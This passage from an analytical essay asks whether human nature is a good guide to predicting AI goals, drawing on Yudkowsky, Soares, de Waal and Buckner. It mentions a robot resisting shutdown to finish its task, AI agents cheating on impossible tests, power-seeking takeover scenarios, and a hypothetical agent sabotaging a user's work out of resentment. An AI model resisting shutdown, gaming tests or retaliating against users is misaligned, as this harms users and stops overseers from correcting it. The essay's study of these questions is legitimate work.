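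A model that can explain a mistake may still make it. In the maze experiment described earlier, a language model sometimes picked up a key it had no use for. That error is trivial compared with seizing power, and Thorstad is right that it does not show a model sacrificing everything to one goal. But GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence, because the model only described what it would do in an imaginary situation.

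Thorstad also argues that we learn little about a machine's goals by counting the bad ones it might have had. A man who helps an old lady across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Having many such options does not make him more likely to take any of them, because his upbringing gave him reasons not to. The comparison works if training shapes a machine's values as reliably as a good upbringing shapes a person's, but people who fear power-seeking AI doubt that it does.

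### Where the charge succeeds

People who fear that a machine would want to rule because intelligent beings want to rule, or that it would resent its makers as a slave resents a master, are projecting human drives onto it. But Pinker, Zador and LeCun go too far if they conclude that a machine can't have such motives unless it evolved. A language model learns from text written by and about ambitious people, and might pick up some of their ambition.

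The charge of projection fails against the claim that a machine could resist shutdown because it had a task to finish. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee resists being switched off because it could not then do so. The robot has no human traits, and Yann LeCun's best replies to the example are about safeguards, not psychology.

Predictions that almost any superintelligence would try to take over the world are more open to the charge of projecting human drives. They tend to rely on the assumptions that the machine always wants more, looks far ahead and doesn't mind what it has to do to get it. These assumptions fit an ambitious tycoon better than a robot that wants one cup of coffee. Someone could defend them without appealing to human nature, for example by showing that companies train agents to get through long tasks despite obstacles, and that this training makes the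 agents persistent in other situations too. The theorems don't provide this kind of evidence about how developers make AI.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, took part in the 2019 discussion and tried to sum it up. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of giving machines the right values, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk. People can take either position without believing that machines have human drives.

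## When human nature is a guide to AI and when it is not

Human minds are the only ones most of us have had to understand in detail, so it is natural to predict what an AI will do by asking what a person would do in its place. This sometimes works, but it is hard to know in advance when it will.

### Expecting kindness

Yudkowsky illustrates how the method can fail unnoticed with the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which monsters carried off women but never men in torn shirts. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, he argues that the artists took the woman's attractiveness as a fact about her, like her height, without ever reasoning that all minds must share human tastes. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the artists put themselves in the monster's place and saw nothing strange in the scene, though they would have found a monster in love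 with a pine tree absurd.

Someone who expects a clever AI to be kind may be wrongly generalizing from people. Most of the clever people they know are fairly decent, and helping someone in trouble seems obvious to them, so they do not ask what would make a machine do it. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky compares this with an error in biology. Before 1966, some biologists expected predators to limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey, as considerate people might. Michael Wade later bred animals in the laboratory under conditions that favoured this kind of restraint in a group. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, which is a way to prevent overcrowding that a considerate person would not think of.

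Yudkowsky argues that the biologists erred by using their own brains to predict a process that works nothing like a brain. But a hopeful prediction about AI need not rest on this mistake. Carlsmith, for example, takes some comfort from how well current models behave in new situations, which is evidence about the models themselves. Pessimists can also project human motives onto AI, for instance by expecting overworked AIs to take revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that argument, although it would support their own conclusion.

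### Expecting clockwork

Yudkowsky and Soares call the opposite of anthropomorphism "mechanomorphism", the habit of assuming that an AI must behave like a "mere machine", rigid and unimaginative. Their main example is a 1989 interview with Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion. Asked whether a computer would ever hold the title, he answered, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He asked whether the interviewer could picture a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview, all of which language models can now do.

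In February 1996 Kasparov played an early version of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. In the first game it offered a pawn for no immediate gain, which he later called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had believed that a computer could not see the long-term value of breaking up an opponent's pawns. Deep Blue had only a simple way of judging a position, but it searched so far ahead that the long-term effects still influenced its choice of move. It also played well without any love of chess or wish to prove itself, though a rising human player who suddenly lost those motives would play much worse.

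Yudkowsky and Soares think Kasparov pictured a human player without intuition and expected the machine to play as badly as that person would. They call this mistake "anthropomorphism with an extra step".

Kasparov lost that game but won the match, partly because he had worked out how the computer behaved. In the other five games he tried not to give it a concrete target, such as a piece to win or a king to attack, because without one it played aimlessly. This worked in 1996, but he lost a match to Deep Blue the following year. He was also right that intuition helps, though wrong to think that nothing else could substitute for it. Stockfish, one of the best modern chess programs, plays better because it includes a neural network that evaluates positions without calculating further moves.

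Yudkowsky and Soares fear that AI will destroy humanity, but they reject the common mechanomorphic story in which a machine does so by carrying out an order without realising that nobody wanted this. They argue that a machine that was good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what the order meant. They also note that people can combine mechanomorphism with anthropomorphism. One premise of the film *The Matrix* is that machines, being cold and logical, feel disgust at human emotion, even though disgust is itself a human emotion.

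### Refusing to see a resemblance

People who study animals have argued about these errors for much longer. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) observed that scientists had no word for seeing too little of ourselves in animals, though they had one for seeing too much. He proposed "anthropodenial", which he defined as blindness to the humanlike traits of other animals or the animal-like traits in ourselves.

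One of de Waal's examples is Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo in Chicago. In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell six metres into her enclosure. She picked him up, cradled him, patted his back and carried him to a doorway. Some scientists suggested this was only a confused maternal instinct, because people had raised her and had used a stuffed animal to teach her to care for a baby. De Waal replied that when a man rescues an injured dog, nobody dismisses his kindness because he grew up around a kennel. Binti Jua also had her own infant on her back, and he thought her far too intelligent to mistake a blond boy in trainers for a young gorilla.

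De Waal's argument depends on kinship. If two closely related species behave the same way, the simplest explanation is that similar mental processes cause the behaviour in both. But he did not think a superficial resemblance was enough. A grinning rhesus monkey may look delighted, but it is signalling submission. A chimpanzee that runs towards another with loud grunts may only be greeting it. He wanted researchers to learn a species' habits first, then use its likeness to us as a source of ideas to test. For example, a researcher who suspects that a chimpanzee gives false alarms to distract others from a theft can work out what would count as proof of deception.

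De Waal later turned this into a rule, quoted in *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It*. The closer a species is to us, the more anthropomorphism helps us understand it and the greater the danger of anthropodenial. With more distant species, anthropomorphism becomes the greater risk.

People can also underrate other minds by judging them against an inflated picture of what humans do, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021). In some comparisons of children and chimpanzees, the children sat on the lap of an adult they knew, while the chimpanzees faced strangers behind a plastic screen. Sceptics overlooked the difference because they assumed human intelligence did not depend on such comforts.

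Buckner finds the same bias in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo played over 100 million games of Go against itself, whereas its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. But the count for humans is often too low. At ten images a second, a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 views of it from different angles, though most people would count this as one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and makes up variations on them, much as sleeping rats mentally explore routes through a maze that they have never taken. Buckner concludes that a fair count might be tens of thousands of examples.

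His article is mainly about perception and games, but people may make the same mistake about goals. Someone who thinks a model's honesty is fake because training rewarded it probably would not say the same of a child whose parents praised her for telling the truth. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not "automatically nice", but neither are people. To find out how humanlike a model's choices are, researchers should compare them with what ordinary people do in the same situation, not with what people think they ought to do. Even a favourable result would not show that the model was safe, because ordinary human failings can do more harm in a system that millions of people use.

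### Models made from human writing

Yudkowsky and Soares expect language models to have inhuman goals, and a critic could accuse them of anthropodenial. Unlike an ape, a model is not related to us, but it learned most of what it knows from human writing. Carlsmith adds that people should be careful about what they count as alien. A model's behaviour may come from a tangle of small mechanisms, but so does a person's, and different mechanisms could produce much the same behaviour. In his view, a model is effectively humanlike if it behaves as people would in situations it was not trained on.

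In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. She may become very good at acting drunk, but she will not get drunk. If she did, her thinking would become sloppy, and she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Someone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore keep her sober. Similarly, a model that has to predict millions of different writers gains little from becoming like any one of them. Our ancestors may have developed empathy by using their own brains as a template for other people's feelings, but the model has no human brain to use in this way.

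This is a good argument about pretraining but less convincing about the training that follows, in which developers reward the model for answering as one consistent character. That is more like the actress playing a single part for the rest of her career than predicting everyone in the bar. Kindness, unlike drunkenness, also need not interfere with accurate prediction. A nurse who cares about her patients may be better at guessing what they need. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a model could come to resemble the character it plays, but say that anyone who expects this must give a further argument for it.

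They also imagine a model trained only on the kind things people have said. They suspect its words might make them cry, but insist its kindness "wouldn't be real". That may be true if real kindness requires a feeling, but not necessarily if kindness only means being reliably moved by other people's interests.

De Waal's argument from kinship does not settle the matter for the critic either. Related species probably behave alike because they inherited similar brains, but a model may behave like us because developers trained it to write what people write and to give answers people like. We should expect this training to produce humanlike behaviour whether or not the model has humanlike goals. Resemblances that nobody trained for, such as GPT-4o's humanlike impatience with delayed payments, are better evidence, but even these show only that the model picked up a human habit, probably from text.

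In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor is confident that today's AI systems cannot feel pain, joy, fear or love, and she thinks they also lack empathy and moral intelligence. But a lack of feelings would not rule out humanlike goals.

Cheung distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human terms to predict what a system will do, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats the system as human in every respect. Strong anthropomorphism can lead people to opposite mistakes. Some conclude that an AI agent will not go to great lengths to pass a pointless test, because no human would, while others conclude that it cannot want to pass the test at all, because it is not human. The OpenAI agents that kept trying to cheat on impossible tasks contradict both conclusions.

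### The economist's maximiser

Some critics suspect that the idea of an AI that pursues one goal without limit is also modeled on humans. In an essay for BuzzFeed, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote that wealthy people in Silicon Valley had "created a devil in their own image", arguing that they expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that is how they run their companies.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, replied that dangerous AIs would be no less dangerous if they really do resemble companies. Both can pursue a target while ignoring human values that they know about. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has little incentive to act on it. Alexander also noted that the theory came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky before technology billionaires took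 it up.

As a psychiatrist, Alexander is wary of explaining beliefs as projection. When a patient says that her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she secretly hates them herself, and later learn that the husband is abusing them. The therapist has explained the woman's belief without checking whether it is true. This is a sound reply to Chiang's charge, but it is no evidence that an AI would behave as Alexander fears. One reader complained that Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang's real subject was the danger of capitalism.

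The suspicion that people project human traits onto AI is more plausible when the traits come from economics instead of from billionaires. Economists have traditionally modelled people as maximising expected utility, although real people often do not. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that advanced AI will maximise expected utility too. Their fears might therefore be based on an idealised model of people that does not describe real ones.

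However, Coyle (2017), in *Homo Economicus, AIs, humans and rats*, notes that animals in many biological experiments also fit the model, behaving as if they were rational maximisers. The attitudes of Silicon Valley cannot explain this behaviour in rats. If the model fits such different creatures, it might fit machines too.

Developers also risk making the assumption true. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) asks why anyone should be surprised that models' choices fit utility theory when developers train them according to its axioms. For example, a grader that gives each answer a single score cannot express circular preferences, so training with one may push the model towards choices that a utility function can describe. If so, the model's consistent choices would be evidence about the training method rather than about what intelligence requires.

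Even a perfect maximiser need not be single-minded. Suppose an agent has 16 hours to divide between making paperclips and helping a neighbour, and its utility is

√(hours on paperclips) + √(hours helping)

Suppose an AI has 16 hours to divide between making paperclips and one other activity, and its utility is the sum of the square roots of the hours it spends on each. If it spends all its time on paperclips, its utility is √16, or 4. If it spends eight hours on each, its utility is 2 × √8, or about 5.7, which is the maximum. Expected utility theory can therefore support a prediction that an AI's choices will be consistent, but not that the AI will care about only one thing. Predicting an obsession requires identifying a cause, such as training that rewards only making more of a single product.

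### A test by causes

Looking for what produces a particular human trait is a more useful way to predict whether an AI will have it than asking whether the AI resembles a person in general, which is a poor guide.

1. Describe the trait by what it leads people to do, and find out what causes it in humans.
2. Check whether the same cause is present in the AI.
3. If it is not, look for another cause that could have a similar effect.

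People like sweet food because their bodies need energy and evolution gave them a taste for sugar. Neither cause applies to a robot vacuum cleaner, and nothing else about how it works would make it want sweet food.

The table applies the test to a language model trained on human text and then rewarded for useful work. It covers five possible causes: usefulness for most goals, primate evolution, having a body, human text, and reward in training.

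| Trait | Main causes in humans | Possible causes in the AI | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Usefulness, primate evolution | Usefulness, human text, reward | Yes |
| Self-preservation | Primate evolution, a body, usefulness | Usefulness, human text | Sometimes as a means to a goal; **unclear** as an end in itself |
| Dominance | Primate evolution, usefulness | Usefulness, human text | No inherited urge; otherwise **unclear** |
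| Empathy | Primate evolution, a body | Human text, reward | Considerate behaviour; **unclear** whether it cares for people's own sake |
| Resentment | Primate evolution | Human text | Resentful language at times; **unclear** whether it would hold a grudge |
| Moral vocabulary | Human speech and text | Human text, reward | Yes |

Planning and moral vocabulary are the easiest humanlike traits to predict in an AI. Planning helps with nearly any long task, and developers reward models for completing such tasks. A model also cannot predict much human writing without learning words such as "fair" and "cruel". But a useful trait does not appear unless some process produces it. Wheels might be useful to a cheetah, but cheetahs do not have them. Similarly, for an AI to protect itself because doing so is useful, it would have to work out that staying on serves its goal, or training would have to reward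 behaviour that happens to keep it running.

This distinction matters for self-preservation and dominance. An AI has no body that feels hunger or pain, so it lacks an important cause of our fear of death. It also has no ancestors that competed for rank. Boudry and Friederich write that intelligent aliens might plausibly share our hunger for power if they had evolved, and that optimists about AI think machines differ from aliens in this respect. Pinker and LeCun are right that a machine need not have an inherited urge for power, but it could still seek control as a means to other goals, or learn ambitions from human writing.

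Empathy is harder to judge because nobody knows exactly what produces it in us. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes treats our innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point for building an AI with good motives. He says that finding code that would produce such motives is an unsolved problem. Developers could instead reward an AI for considerate answers, but this could also produce an AI that is considerate only when being so earns a high score.

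Most of the uncertain cases are uncertain because the models learn from human text. That text describes saints, tyrants and people who hold grudges for decades, so a model that learns from it can portray almost any human trait. According to the persona account, which traits it acts on depends on the character that later training selects. The test gives clearer results for systems that never learn from text. For example, the agent that learned to run right in CoinRun had no moral vocabulary and no stories of revenge to imitate.

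Looking at what causes an AI's motives can also reveal some that we would miss by asking only what a person would want. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* calls reward-seeking the most notable candidate for an unintended AI motive. Students usually want high marks because marks help them get something else or please someone, but an AI might want a high score for its own sake. The essay suggests that developers could often satisfy this desire cheaply.

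Researchers could investigate the unclear cases by changing the suspected cause. To study resentment, they could let an agent remember a user who had insulted it, then give it a chance to spoil that user's work if it accepted a lower score. People with a grudge will often accept a loss to get even. If the agent did the same, the researchers could train a similar model from scratch on text without stories of revenge. If that model did not retaliate, the stories were probably part of the cause. If it still did, they would have to look for another cause, perhaps in the rewards they had given it.
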